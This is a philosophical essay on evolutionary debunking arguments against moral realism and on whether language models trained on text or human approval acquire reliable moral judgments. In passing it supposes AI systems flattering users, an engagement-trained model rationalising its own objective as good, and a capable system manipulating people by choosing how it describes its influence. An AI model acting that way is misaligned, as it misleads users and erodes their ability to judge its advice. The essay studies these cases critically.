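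The philosopher Erik Wielenberg proposes our cognitive faculties as the third factor, mainly to defend beliefs about rights. According to *Sweeping Contingency Under the Rug (Part 3)*, a critical article on the Christian website Moral Apologetics, Wielenberg holds that certain faculties give their owner moral properties, such as rights, in every possible world. The same faculties also lead their owner to form moral beliefs, though he treats this link as contingent. On his account, a creature that can believe it has rights must already have the faculties that give it rights, so its belief is true. This is a little like the belief that you are thinking, which can't be mistaken.

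Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* points out that this argument assumes that rights exist and depend on cognitive faculties. Wielenberg cites wide agreement about this connection, but a debunker will say that evolution explains the agreement too.

Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* starts from the claim that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for whoever feels it. Ancestors who enjoyed nutritious food, sex and their children's welfare pursued them more vigorously and left more descendants. People also tend to judge that what they enjoy is good. So if pleasure is usually good, most of what evolution led us to value in this way is good because it is pleasant.

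This match would hold even if we had evolved differently. If we had evolved to enjoy eating grass, eating it would have been pleasant and therefore usually good, and we would have thought it was good. On Skarsaune's view, evolution determined which things give us pleasure, and so which things are good for us and which we value, but it didn't make pleasure good.

Street had anticipated an appeal to pain. She argued that a sensation is a pain only if the creature feeling it is unreflectively inclined to take it as bad, which makes its badness depend on an attitude. Skarsaune replies that she confuses disliking a sensation with judging it to be bad. Realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel accept that pain involves dislike or aversion, and deny only that its badness depends on anyone's judgment.

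Skarsaune doesn't try to prove that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. He argues that if they aren't, many or most of our evaluative beliefs are false whatever their origin, including the beliefs that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin and that root-canal surgery is better with an anesthetic. It would then be no objection to realism that it implies these beliefs are false, because the implication would be correct.

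This is a good answer to Street's charge that realism makes most of our values probably mistaken. It helps someone less if they have lost their reason to think that pleasure is good, because the argument is the same whether or not pleasure is good. Skarsaune also concedes that evolution may have misled us where pleasure and pain aren't involved, for example by disposing us to favor our own group. He thinks such tendencies influence us less, since most people he knows reject group favoritism, but admits that this part of his case is less conclusive.

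Killoren (2021) gives the most general version in *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*. In an example from Harman, an observer sees a hoodlum set fire to a cat. The cat's pain makes the act wrong, and it also leads the observer to believe that the act is wrong. Killoren extends this to moral beliefs in general. He argues that the ordinary facts that make acts right or wrong also explain our beliefs about them, and that those beliefs are usually correct. He needs no special premise about survival or pleasure, but he must assume that our sense of which facts matter is roughly right.

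### Moving the coincidence

One objection is that all these replies assume some moral truth in order to defend moral belief. Korman and Locke, in *Evolutionary Debunking and Moral Relativism*, write that third-factor theorists "seem to unabashedly beg the question", but they reject this charge in their fullest treatment of such replies. If you always needed independent evidence that a faculty was reliable before using it, you would need a second faculty to supply the evidence, a third to check the second, and so on. If you could never argue from a faculty's results to its reliability, you couldn't defend the reliability of eyesight, because studying eyes requires looking at them. Bhogal also thinks realists are allowed to assume that their moral beliefs are true at this stage. To argue that it is no coincidence that moral beliefs match the truth, you have to suppose that they match and then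 explain why.

The explanation can still be a bad one. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, quoted by Carlsmith, objects that Enoch's proposal succeeds only in "relocating the point at which a coincidence must be posited". The question of why our beliefs would match the moral truth becomes the question of why selection, which operates without regard to goodness, happened to favor something good.

Enoch accepts that "a miracle remains" and that it makes his theory somewhat less plausible, though he thinks the loss is tolerable. He has replaced a separate coincidence for each of our many moral beliefs with a single one, which would be real progress if that one were small. But Carlsmith points out that Rosie also needs only one coincidence, between what reminds Merkel of apple pie and what is in the envelope, and she would be foolish to count on it.

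Mogensen has since argued that realists need not find such a coincidence unacceptable, and compares it to the fine-tuning problem in cosmology. The constants of physics seem to fall in the narrow range that permits life, and people disagree about whether this needs a special explanation. The comparison gives us good reason not to assume that every striking match must have one. But physicists can measure the constants, so they know that the match exists. The realist's evidence that selection aimed at something good consists of the moral beliefs that the coincidence leads us to doubt.

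Bhogal argues that a match between two things may still be a coincidence even if they have a common cause. Suppose you and a friend each toss a coin at home every day, and the two coins always match. The Big Bang is a common cause of both series of tosses, but it isn't a satisfying explanation of why they match. Similarly, suppose two balls collide in midair, fly onto different balconies and each strike the high A on a piano. The collision explains why each note was played, but it is still a coincidence that the notes are the same.

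Scientists reason this way too. The faint radiation left over from the early universe has almost the same temperature, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, in every direction. On some versions of the Big Bang theory, the regions it comes from were always too far apart to have influenced one another. These theories could still cite the state of the early universe as a common cause of the matching temperatures. But according to Bhogal, physicists considered the match a coincidence on such theories, and a powerful reason to reject them.

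One way to tell a good common cause from a bad one is to ask what would have happened if the cause had been different. If your friend had intended to go to the cinema, both her location and your belief about it would have changed, so your belief would still have matched. If the balls had collided at a slightly different angle, they would probably have struck two different notes. Skarsaune's account passes this test for changes in what we enjoy. But neither his account nor Enoch's gives a reason to expect our beliefs to follow the basic moral truths. Even if survival turns out to have no value, selection would still have made us value it.

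### When anyone could say the same

Korman and Locke's main objection is that people whose beliefs are plainly unjustified can reason in the same way. In their example, Martians tell Jack that protons cause certain streaks in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. He later learns that the Martians had done no physics and chose the word "proton" because they liked its sound. When an ordinary source then tells him that someone has fired a proton through the chamber, he concludes that there is a streak in it.

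The proton explains both the streak and Jack's belief, so he has a third-factor explanation of why he is right. But he can construct it only by relying on what the Martians told him, which he should have stopped believing. Korman and Locke think realists are in the same position once they concede that moral facts don't explain their moral beliefs. On their view, realists who concede this are no longer entitled to the premise that survival is good, so they can't use it in a third-factor explanation.

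It is hard to state a general rule that excludes Jack's belief without also excluding reasonable ones. If a belief had to explain the fact it is about, or be explained by it, the belief about the concert would be excluded. So would the belief that smoke is coming out of the chimney, when you infer it from seeing a fire in the hearth. Korman and Locke therefore suggest a looser rule, that a belief must have an explanatory connection with some facts in the same domain. In the case of the fire, past observations of smoke and chimneys provide this connection.

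Killoren replies that what the looser rule implies depends on what counts as a domain. If facts about the distant future form a domain, the rule forbids astronomers from believing that the sun will burn out in five billion years. If a belief needs a connection only to some facts in a wider domain, realists can satisfy the rule, because moral facts belong in the same domain as the facts that make acts right or wrong, such as the cat's pain, and those facts do explain moral beliefs.

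Killoren is right that the rule needs more work, but his own defense is too easy to copy. One of Street's imaginary creatures thinks that if an object is purple, that is a reason to scream at it. The creature could say that the object's color explains both why it ought to scream and why it believes it ought to. The rule we settle on should not let the creature dispel its doubts this way.

Realists can reply that everyone's most basic faculties are in this position. Carlsmith discusses a version of this reply by the philosopher Selim Berker, who imagines a history book of unknown origin. The book includes a story about how people checked books of this kind for accuracy and destroyed the unreliable ones. Berker thinks this story gives us no reason to trust the book, and that evidence from our senses about their own reliability likewise gives us no reason to trust them.

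Carlsmith agrees that the case is difficult, but imagines a second book, which states that a king's monkey wrote it by jumping on pens and that it happens to be accurate. If we had some initial reason to trust both books, only the second book's account of its origin would undermine our trust. He thinks a realist who accepts that moral facts have no effects is like someone with the second book. The comparison seems fair, though it shows that the realist has a special problem without showing exactly which rule the realist has broken.

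### What the witch adds

Carlsmith thinks some third factors are perfectly good, and he changes Rosie's case to include one. A witch throws a dart at the periodic table and writes an instruction to maximize whichever element it hits. She puts the instruction in the envelope and makes Merkel associate that element with apple pie. Rosie's attraction to helium is now strong evidence about what the envelope says, even though the envelope never influenced her.

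Even an unreliable witch would help. Suppose the dart was equally likely to hit any of the 118 elements, and the spell on Merkel works 90% of the time. When it fails, she names an element at random. If Rosie knows this, she should be about 90% confident that the element named in the envelope is helium, compared with less than 1% if she knows only that some element is named there.

The witch succeeds because she influences both Rosie's attitudes and the contents of the envelope. Selection influenced our attitudes but not whether survival is good. Enoch links survival to goodness by adding a moral premise, but nothing in his account connects our belief in that premise with its truth.

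A third factor can explain how someone with sound principles gets particular cases right, but not how anyone came to have sound principles. If the hoodlum had been brushing the cat instead of hurting it, the act would have been innocent and the observer would have thought so. The cat's pain therefore works like the witch's dart, as long as it really is wrong to cause pain for fun.

A god who valued goodness could fill this gap by giving people accurate moral beliefs. Brian Cutter suggests that realists may do best to accept axiarchism, roughly the view that the natural world exists and has some of its basic features because it is good that it does. Only some forms of this view involve God. If axiarchism is true, the accuracy of our moral beliefs need not be a major coincidence. But realists who accept it would have to give up fitting their theory to a purely natural account of the world.

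### Copying people whom selection steered toward the good

The simplest version for language models extends the human explanation by two steps. Selection favored survival, which is good, so it led people to value many good things. People wrote about those things, and the model learned their values by predicting what they wrote. For example, feeding children helps them survive, which explains why it is good, why people approve of it, and why a model trained on their writing classifies it as good.

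If Enoch's explanation works for people, a realist has little reason to reject this extension. The debunker can't object merely that nobody checked the training text for moral truth, since nobody checked our ancestors' beliefs either. But the extension is no stronger than the original explanation, and the model's moral beliefs can match the moral truth less closely when it picks up the writers' errors or copies their views badly.

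Enoch's explanation also helps least with the questions people most want advice about. Survival has something to do with whether to feed a child, but much less with whether to tell a friend that her novel is dull. Selection favored the survival of people's own descendants, so even if Enoch is right that survival is at least somewhat good, that gives us little reason to expect human moral beliefs about fish to be accurate. We would have no more reason to expect accuracy from a model that copied those beliefs.

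Skarsaune's account also applies to trained systems, with a similar limit, because evolution matched people's values to human pleasures. Most people enjoy company, so a model trained on their writing might recommend company for everyone, though it would often be bad for a solitary animal such as an octopus. If the model had feelings, human writing might also be a poor guide to what was good for it.

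Wielenberg's account is harder to extend to trained systems. In his view, a person who believes they have rights must have the faculties that give them rights. But a model can learn to claim rights from text in which many people claim them, so its claim doesn't show that it has those faculties. A realist could answer that a system without those faculties has no real beliefs about rights and only produces the words. Finding out whether the model has the faculties would still require evidence other than its claim.

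### Rewarding what people approve of

Approval training suggests a more direct link. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine is safe for a child, and the model answers clearly and accurately. The answer is good to give because it helps the parent and the child. People are also likely to rate it highly because it helps, so training reinforces it. The benefit to people would then be a third factor that explains both why an answer is good and why the model learned to give it.

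This explanation needs a moral premise, that benefiting people is good, and an empirical premise, that people approve of what benefits them. Researchers can test the empirical premise, which is an advantage over Enoch's claim about survival. They could ask people to rate advice and check months later how well it served them. The premise probably holds for many practical questions, but the evidence on flattery suggests it often fails when people ask about their own quarrels.

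Even a strong link between approval and benefit would not be enough, because an answer can be good for someone without being true. Suppose the woman who read her sister's diary enjoys hearing that she did nothing wrong. By Skarsaune's premise, her enjoyment is probably good for her, so training that rewards the reassuring answer has led the model to produce something with a little value. But her enjoyment does not make the model's judgment about reading the diary correct.

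In the evolutionary case, people judge that the things they enjoy are good, but the woman in the diary case enjoys the answer, not the treatment of her sister that the answer is about. The explanation also leaves out the sister, whose interests may not affect the rating at all. Skarsaune distinguishes what is good for the person who feels the pleasure from what everyone has reason to promote, and a realist who relies on approval has to argue from the first to the second.

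The direct version therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the realist wants. A model trained on approval may tend to give answers that benefit people, and its judgments about what helps them may be fairly accurate when they can tell whether they have been helped. This is some reason to trust its advice about a recipe or a bus route, but much less reason to trust its judgments about what people owe one another.

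### Developers who meant well

Natural selection had no intentions, but developers might choose a training objective because they think its results will be good. Their judgment would then explain why the model values what it does. At first sight, the developers resemble the witch, who arranged for Rosie's attitudes to match the envelope.

Developers can play the witch's part for rules they make themselves. Suppose a company writes rules for its online forum and trains a model on them to moderate posts. If the model judges that a post breaks the rules, its judgment is good evidence that the post does, because the company determined both the rules and what the model learned about them. But a company can't make cruelty acceptable by writing a rule that permits it, at least if realism is true. In the moral case, developers have the witch's power over Rosie, because they can shape what the model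 believes, but they lack her power over the envelope, because they can't change the moral facts.

The developers' judgment could still be useful if it reflected the moral facts. But a realist who uses Enoch's argument to show that it does is again arguing that the system inherits its moral reliability from humans, in this case from a few developers rather than millions of writers.

The designed version also includes a questionable claim about developers' motives. Developers use next-token prediction largely because it produces capable models, so their choice doesn't show that they approve of what people have written. They use approval training partly to make products that people will want. Even a developer with excellent values may choose a training objective for reasons that have little to do with those values.

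Design has one advantage over selection, because developers can notice that an objective is doing harm and change it. If a model told lonely users to avoid their friends, its developers could see this and correct it. Their choice of objective therefore depends partly on how it affects people. This makes a model more likely to respect values that the developers already hold and can apply to what they see, but it does not test whether those values are correct.

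### A model that approves of its own objective

A model could make Enoch's argument with engagement in place of survival. Suppose it was trained to maximize the time people spend on an app and has come to value whatever keeps them there. When a user asks whether its training gave it good values, the model replies that engagement is good and that its training favored judgments that promote engagement, so its training tracked the good.

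The other realist arguments apply to the model just as easily. Skarsaune's would be that if engagement isn't good, most of the model's values are mistaken anyway, so a theory that implies they are mistaken is accurate. Killoren's would be that keeping people on the app both makes a recommendation right and explains why the model believes it is right. A defender could add that this belief is safe, since training would have produced it in any situation that could easily have arisen. But Rosie could also have claimed that her belief was safe when her attitudes and the envelope's contents were both fixed, and it didn't help her.

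Suppose a hundred models are each trained to maximize a different objective, and each is convinced that its own objective matters most. Every one of them can argue that its training tracked the good, but at most one is right about what matters most. The argument may be valid in each case, but because every model can give it, hearing it from one of them is no evidence that this model is right.

A realist might reply that survival is good and engagement isn't. Korman and Locke allow people to start from their moral beliefs without proving them to every sceptic, so the realist can consistently reject the model's premise and keep Enoch's. But the same standard also permits keeping the model's premise and rejecting Enoch's. Someone with no view about either premise would have no reason to prefer the realist's explanation.

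The model's premise may be true if it is only that engagement is somewhat good. People enjoy many apps, and by Skarsaune's standard that enjoyment is usually good for them. But this wouldn't show that the model can judge whether a teenager should put down the phone and sleep. Enoch's argument has a similar gap, because many objectives overlap with something somewhat good, and such an overlap is poor evidence of reliability when goods conflict.

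A better reason for rejecting the model's argument is that we can test the value of engagement against other things we care about, such as whether users sleep less, see their friends less or wish they had stopped sooner. People test what selection favored in the same way. They use contraception and adopt unrelated children, and many condemn favoritism toward their own group. A model that valued only engagement would have nothing to test it against.

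A language model trained to increase engagement would probably have more material for criticizing that objective, because in pretraining it would have read people's complaints about wasted evenings. If it condemned the objective, that would be evidence that something other than engagement training had shaped its values, which would weaken the debunker's claim that the objective explains everything the model believes. But it wouldn't show that the other influence tracked moral truth, just as people's condemnation of what selection favored doesn't show that whatever else shaped their values did.

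The realist might also argue that people learn that pain is bad by feeling it, whereas nobody experiences the value of time spent on an app in a comparable way. If that is right, the realist's case differs from the engagement model's. But the argument then rests on the experience of pain and no longer needs a claim about what selection aimed at.

Korman and Locke would reject the model's argument because, even if engagement is good, its goodness does not help explain why the model values it. Their objection holds however confident the model is and however unlikely it was to believe anything else. A realist can use the same objection only by claiming that moral facts help explain human moral beliefs, a claim that third-factor explanations were supposed to make unnecessary.

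## Natural moral facts, general reasoning and attitude-dependent truth as replies

Moral naturalists claim that moral facts help to explain moral beliefs. Facts about what people need or what helps them cooperate affect who survives, what people come to believe and what they write down. If moral facts are of this kind, moral truth may have influenced both evolution and training.

### Facts about needs and cooperation

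The philosopher David Copp has developed a detailed theory of this kind. In *Morality in a Natural World*, he tries to explain the authority of moral judgments without giving up realism. His answer is that moral facts are natural and so is their authority over us, a view he states in general form in *Varieties of Moral Naturalism* (2012). On his "society-centered" theory, very roughly, a moral rule is correct if accepting it would help a society meet its needs. Societies need their members to cooperate, and people cooperate more readily when they can rely on one another's promises, so by this standard a rule against breaking promises is correct.

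*Darwinism and Moral Realism* examines Copp's exchange with Street and explains that Copp accepts her adaptive link account, on which moral judgments spread because they led to useful responses. But if those responses often helped groups meet their needs, our moral beliefs will roughly match the moral facts as Copp understands them. He calls this "quasi-tracking".

Street agrees that the judgments realists call true overlap with the ones that helped our ancestors. She wants to know why they overlap, and Artiga, in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, doubts that Copp has explained this. Artiga instead defends the tracking account by arguing that it doesn't compete with the adaptive link account.

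Artiga's main example is the cockroach, which has fine hairs at its rear that respond to moving air. A puff of air often means that a predator is approaching, and the neurons attached to the hairs make the insect run the other way. To explain why cockroaches have this system, a biologist must mention both that the neurons fired often enough when a predator was near and that their firing made the insect run. Similarly, the belief that parents should care for their children might have spread because it was true and because it led parents to feed them. Artiga claims only that the adaptive link account is no reason to deny that moral beliefs track something, and he doesn't claim to have shown that they do.

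But if there had been no predators, running from puffs of air would have wasted energy, and the system would not have evolved. In contrast, if there had been no non-natural moral facts and everything else had been the same, parents who fed their children would still have left more descendants. The comparison therefore gives non-naturalists little support. It supports Copp's view much more, because approving of promise-keeping would have been far less useful to our ancestors if keeping promises had done nothing for cooperation.

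Training on prediction also rewards a model for representing facts about needs and cooperation. Suppose that during a drought, a town council closes the only well to migrant workers. A model will better predict the rest of a news report about the closure if it represents that the workers will go thirsty, some may steal water and others will leave. If moral facts consist of facts like these, the model has learned some moral facts, partly because those facts affected what happened and therefore what reporters wrote.

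However, this information might not affect how the model uses the word "wrong". If reporters stopped condemning such closures, training on their articles would change the model's predictions about condemnation but not its representation of thirst, which would still help to predict thefts and departures. A naturalist who thinks that wrongness is a matter of harm might therefore do better to ask a model what the closure will do to people than whether it is wrong.

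### Which natural property is the moral one?

Closing the well might meet the town's needs, so it could be permissible on a theory that considers only the needs of the townspeople. If wrongness is instead identified with causing avoidable suffering, the workers' thirst counts as much as anyone's. A model can represent both the town's needs and the workers' suffering in detail, but its success in predicting the news is no evidence about which of them determines whether the council acted wrongly.

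Street thinks the debunking question returns because a naturalist has to find out which natural property goodness is. Naturalists such as Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink say we do this through moral theory. We start from the judgments we are surest of, such as that Hitler was morally depraved, and work out which natural features make them true. But if selection influenced those judgments, we can ask how that influence relates to the truth about which natural property goodness is.

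If natural selection shaped our moral judgments in a way unrelated to which natural property goodness is, those judgments may track the wrong property. If selection led us to the right one, the naturalist must explain how knowing which property is goodness helped our ancestors. They clearly needed to know who would share food with them, but it is much harder to see why they needed to know that goodness consists in sharing food.

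One reply lets people's attitudes determine which property is the moral one. Street's example is Peter Railton's account of a person's own good, which is roughly what that person would want to want if fully informed. If Ann would want to want a long life, then a long life is good for her, though it would stop being good for her if her attitudes changed enough. Street's dilemma doesn't apply to this account, but only because she doesn't count it as realism. She later reached a similar verdict on Copp's theory, according to a passage from her reply to him that the forum commenter angra mainyu quotes.

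A naturalist might instead say that our actual attitudes fix which property our word "good" refers to, and that the word would still refer to that property however our attitudes changed. A model trained on our writing would presumably inherit the word with its reference, so it could be right or wrong by the same standard as we are. Street objects that creatures with very different attitudes could say the same about their own word. Each side would then be right about what it calls "good", and neither could accuse the other of a mistake.

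Naturalism still allows a kind of test that non-naturalism can't. If someone has good grounds for identifying wrongness with causing avoidable suffering, researchers can test a model's moral judgments against facts about suffering. They could look for practices that writers condemn although nobody suffers, or accept although many people do, and see whether the model's verdicts follow the writers' views or the facts about suffering. But they would need those grounds before running the test. The model's agreement that suffering is what matters wouldn't supply them, since the model learned from people who often say so.

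### Moral truth as a by-product of reasoning

Realists who reject naturalism often appeal to our ability to reason. Parfit suggested that selection favored this ability directly. A more cautious version is that our ancestors needed general intelligence to find food and outwit rivals, and their descendants used it to discover moral truths. Street replied that a specialized capacity for detecting moral truth is no more likely to arise by accident than a fully developed eye.

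In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer denies that we have a dedicated moral sense, which he thinks was Street's main target. He thinks moral knowledge is the same kind of knowledge as mathematics and other subjects we can learn about without observation, so whatever reliable faculty gives us that knowledge can also give us some moral knowledge. He allows that only a small minority of our moral beliefs may qualify as knowledge.

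This is a fair answer to the comparison with the eye. But a faculty can be reliable about one subject and unreliable about another, so Huemer needs evidence that ours is reliable about ethics. His evidence is that, over the centuries, many societies have come to value equality and individual dignity more and to oppose needless violence. Every country has outlawed slavery. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, which he attributes partly to changing values. He argues that the best explanation of this trend is that liberal values are correct and people have gradually recognized it.

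The trend is real, but it has other possible explanations. Societies copy successful neighbors, and groups that gain political power can demand better treatment. Either process could spread liberal values whether or not they were true. Liberal answers from models add nothing to Huemer's evidence, because the models learned from a lot of text that people wrote after the change.

William FitzPatrick also thinks that debunking arguments "fall far short of their debunking ambitions". McKay explains that FitzPatrick thinks careful reflection can free us from evolution's influence. If someone asks why we think it wrong for the Taliban to deprive girls of basic human goods, we cite features that make it wrong, such as its cruelty and injustice. On FitzPatrick's account, we believe it is wrong because we have grasped those reasons, so a complete explanation of our belief must include them.

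McKay objects that reflection can't begin until we have some idea of what makes an act wrong. If that idea came from earlier reflection, the same question arises about that reflection. If it came from emotional experience, as FitzPatrick sometimes suggests, it depends on emotional dispositions we inherited from evolution. McKay compares the realist to a scientist who learns that his assistants have given him inaccurate data. One of them assures him that careful reflection on the data will lead him to the right conclusions.

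FitzPatrick says this kind of objection assumes that our moral beliefs are mostly mistaken. McKay replies that it assumes only that our starting intuitions are probably misleading, and concludes from this that the beliefs we derive from them are too. That is a good reply if nearly all the intuitions are bad. But if enough of them are sound, reflection might correct the others, much as a scientist with twenty thermometers, three of them broken, can find the broken ones by comparing readings. Reflection would still miss an error that all the intuitions share.

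### Philosophical competence in AI systems

The parallel hope for AI is that a system with enough general intelligence will also become good at moral philosophy. In an essay for the research organization Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog points out that evolution never selected for solving philosophical problems, yet people know many things they can't directly verify, such as that the universe did not spring into existence five minutes ago with false signs of age. Developers may select for philosophical competence more directly than evolution did. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

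A debunker can accept the example of the five-minute-old universe. People reject that theory using habits of reasoning that also help them interpret footprints and smoke, and their ancestors got corrective feedback from the world when those habits failed. Training on verifiable rewards gives models similar feedback in mathematics and programming. Neither kind of feedback directly corrects a false belief about who matters morally.

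Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges the resulting worry that reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more consistent. Suppose a system starts with the beliefs that only creatures able to make agreements matter morally and that human babies matter. A good reasoner will quickly notice that these conflict, because babies can't make agreements. It can give up either belief, and if it holds the first more firmly, it may conclude that babies don't matter. A better reasoner would notice the conflict sooner but might resolve it the same way.

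The small Gemma model that Google DeepMind trained on moral arguments the model had generated showed a weaker version of this problem. Training made it more consistent but no better at resisting a one-sided story.

Another proposal in the Forethought essay relies on people often being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reached, and developers would use the grades to improve the systems. The improved systems would grade the next generation, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this might never lead to agreement, since an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well. The plan is also a form of approval training, so any weakness the philosophers have for a certain style of argument could pass from one generation of systems to the next.

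### Choosing the best reasoners

Bentham's Bulldog considers Shulman's plan arguably the most promising. It would put moral questions to whichever AI system did best on questions with checkable answers. The systems would be superintelligent and have different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to forming beliefs. They might differ in how much weight they give intuitions, whether they trust judgments about particular cases or general principles, and how they trade simplicity against fit with the data. The tests could come from mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and developers could consult a mixture of the best systems rather than only the top one.

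This could remove errors that affect both kinds of question. People often neglect the size of a problem because they can't picture large numbers. A system with the same fault would forecast epidemics badly, so it would do badly on the tests. A system that passed might also judge better how much more it matters to save ten thousand people than a hundred.

Developers can't use the tests to choose between moral starting points that don't affect the scores. Suppose they build eight systems by combining each of four sets of reasoning rules with either the view that every creature's pain matters or the view that only human pain does. The two systems with the best-scoring rules get equal scores, because neither view about pain helps to prove a theorem or predict an election. These systems may still disagree about whether a fish's pain matters, and their scores give us no reason to believe one over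 the other.

Developers also have to decide which tests matter most, because a rule such as trusting general principles over particular cases might work well in mathematics and badly in forecasting. Moral philosophers already disagree about that rule. Many utilitarians follow a simple principle even when its implications seem terrible, while their critics treat a terrible implication as evidence against the principle. If different tests favored different rules, developers would need a view about which subject ethics most resembles, which is part of what these philosophers disagree about.

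Bentham's Bulldog hopes that training superintelligence might also produce generally accurate intuitions. That is possible, and Shulman's plan would at least reject systems whose reasoning fails where we can check it. The plan would work well for choosing a moral adviser among systems whose moral starting points were roughly right, but it would do little to identify those systems.

### If moral truth depends on attitudes

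Street's own response is constructivism, which in her version holds that you have a reason to do something if you would still judge that you do after testing all your evaluative judgments against one another. So someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if that judgment would not survive the test. But there is no further truth that the surviving judgments could fail to match. Breaking your bones is bad because you take it to be bad and would still do so after reflection. Selection helps explain why you take it to be bad, but that doesn't discredit the judgment.

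Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. Nobody worries that history has led us away from the true rules about forks, because if our attitudes had been different, the rules would have been too. To apply this reply to a language model, we have to decide whose attitudes determine whether its moral judgments are true.

Suppose moral truth depends on the model's own attitudes. If training has led the model to value whatever keeps people on an app, as in the earlier example, and that value survives the model's reflection, then the model really does have a reason to keep a teenager scrolling at midnight. Its developers have the power that Carlsmith's witch had over Rosie. By training the model differently, they can change both what it judges and what is true for it, so its judgments will tend to match the truth. But this match doesn't help the teenager, because what she has reason to do depends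 on her own attitudes. On this view, the debunking argument fails, and the model's values can't be used as evidence about hers.

It is also unclear whether a model has attitudes of the required kind. Street describes an evaluative judgment as a conscious mental state, and the simplest kind of valuing as an experience of being pushed or pulled toward something. A stable disposition to condemn cruelty may be enough for belief in the thin sense but not for valuing in Street's sense. If it isn't enough for valuing, nothing is good or bad from the model's point of view, and its moral judgments would have to be about someone else's values.

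Users are more likely to want a model whose judgments reflect human attitudes. If moral truth depends on those attitudes, the second premise of the training version is false, because moral truth would affect what training produces. If our attitudes had been different, the moral facts, the training text and the ratings would have been different too. The model's judgments can therefore be evidence of moral truth if training captures the relevant attitudes accurately.

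Researchers have measured how accurately models represent existing attitudes by comparing the models' estimates with surveys of everyday norms. But most constructivists care about the attitudes people would have after reflection, which are harder to measure. Bentham's Bulldog argues that truths that depend on such attitudes should still be easier for AI to discover than attitude-independent ones, because we can in principle check what people would care about in other circumstances.

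In one such check, researchers could ask a model to predict what people would think about medical experiments on pigs once they knew the relevant facts. They could then give volunteers a week with the evidence and with advocates from each side, and compare the volunteers' conclusions with the prediction. No such study could give anyone full information, so it would only approximate what constructivists have in mind. If groups that heard the same arguments in different orders reached different conclusions, there might be no single reflective view for the model to predict.

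This reply also has a moral drawback. If everyone, after full reflection, still cared nothing about fish, a realist could say that they were all making a terrible mistake. But a constructivist who counts only human attitudes would have to say that they were not mistaken, and that a model which agreed with them was correct.

### Can debunking arguments reach constructivism?

Dale and Saad doubt that making moral truth depend on attitudes protects it from debunking. They imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose that fully informed reflection would lead people to give up this belief because of certain facts about evolution. For instance, people might stop endorsing their horror of waste after learning that it is left over from ancestral famines. If moral truth is whatever survives such reflection, evidence for those evolutionary facts is evidence that the belief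 is false.

Constructivism can make a debunking explanation more damaging to particular judgments. If people would abandon the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer once they understood why they have a taste for punishment, Greene's evolutionary explanation would be evidence that wrongdoers don't deserve it. For a realist, the same explanation would only undercut the belief. Constructivism could have a similar effect for a model. If the model's judgments are supposed to match what people would endorse on reflection, then evidence that people would reject a judgment after learning its history is evidence that the model is wrong.

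Dale and Saad's other main doubt is about constructivism itself. The claim that moral truth depends on our attitudes seems to be true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of it. If so, evolution may have influenced philosophers' beliefs about it too, and a debunker can ask why those beliefs would be accurate. Dale and Saad add that even if realism made it impossible to say which values AI should have, realism could still be true.

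Street can answer that constructivism is itself true because of our attitudes. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, explains what this commits her to. If kindness is good because of our attitudes, then the fact that our attitudes make kindness good must also hold because of our attitudes, and so must the fact about that fact, and so on. Berker allows that a limited set of attitudes might support the whole series. But he says the view is so strong that David Lewis and Bernard Williams, two of Street's examples of antirealists, would no longer qualify.

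Berker thinks Street's arguments threaten her own constructivism as much as they threaten realism. He separates an evolutionary argument, which he thinks realists can answer fairly easily, from the much older problem of how anyone can justify trusting their most basic faculties without relying on them. Giving up realism doesn't solve that problem. But it does change the situation for a language model, because human attitudes affect the text it learns from and non-natural facts may not. Anyone who relies on that difference needs a reason to accept constructivism other than that it would make the model's judgments easier to trust.

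### Philosophy that people would endorse

Developers may not have to settle whether realism is true before deciding how AI systems should reason about ethics. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argues that these systems should do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. He calls it "human-like" instead of "correct" because there may be no objectively correct way to do philosophy. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

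He thinks this matters because philosophy is partly a way of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, which AI systems will often have to do. People can broadly agree about cruelty and still disagree about medical experiments on pigs. There may be several reasonable ways to extend our moral practices to such a case, none uniquely correct, and we may still care a great deal which one a system uses. Teaching a system our way might be more like raising it in a particular culture than like teaching it physics.

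Carlsmith distinguishes being able to do this kind of philosophy from being disposed to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability, since a superintelligent system would know how people extend their concepts. Getting a system to reason that way when it makes its own decisions is harder. Developers therefore can't count on general intelligence alone to produce the disposition, because a system could predict exactly what we would conclude about the pigs after years of reflection and still act on a different conclusion.

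He doesn't think a system has to reason exactly as people do. An AI system with a slightly different concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", might still behave honestly in every case that matters. He also accepts that different people might endorse different kinds of philosophy, and leaves open whose version developers should use. He suggests that developers collect good examples of people extending a concept in a real situation, and study how AI systems change their views when given a chance to reflect. He points out that researchers can observe where people come to agree on an ethical question, but that this agreement doesn't settle whether they are right.

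He worries most about manipulation. Everyone agrees that brainwashing is manipulative, but it is much less clear when emotional rhetoric is. A very capable system might be able to predict that a person would approve of some form of influence if it were described one way and object if it were described another. The system can't settle the matter just by asking the person, because its choice of description would determine the answer.

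The same difficulty affects anyone who thinks that moral truth depends on human attitudes. A system that can change those attitudes can persuade people to agree with its moral judgments. A constructivist will want to exclude attitudes that people hold only because they were manipulated. But we then have to say which kinds of influence are acceptable, and the system may already have influenced our answer.

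## Whether the argument also undermines mathematical and empirical concepts

Moral realists can object that debunking arguments prove too much. Evolution shaped our ability to count as well as our concern for our children, and a language model learned both "7 + 5 = 12" and "cruelty is wrong" by predicting text. Yet hardly anyone thinks that 7 + 5 would stop being 12 if our attitudes changed. If the same reasoning would discredit arithmetic, and arithmetic is sound, the reasoning must be flawed.

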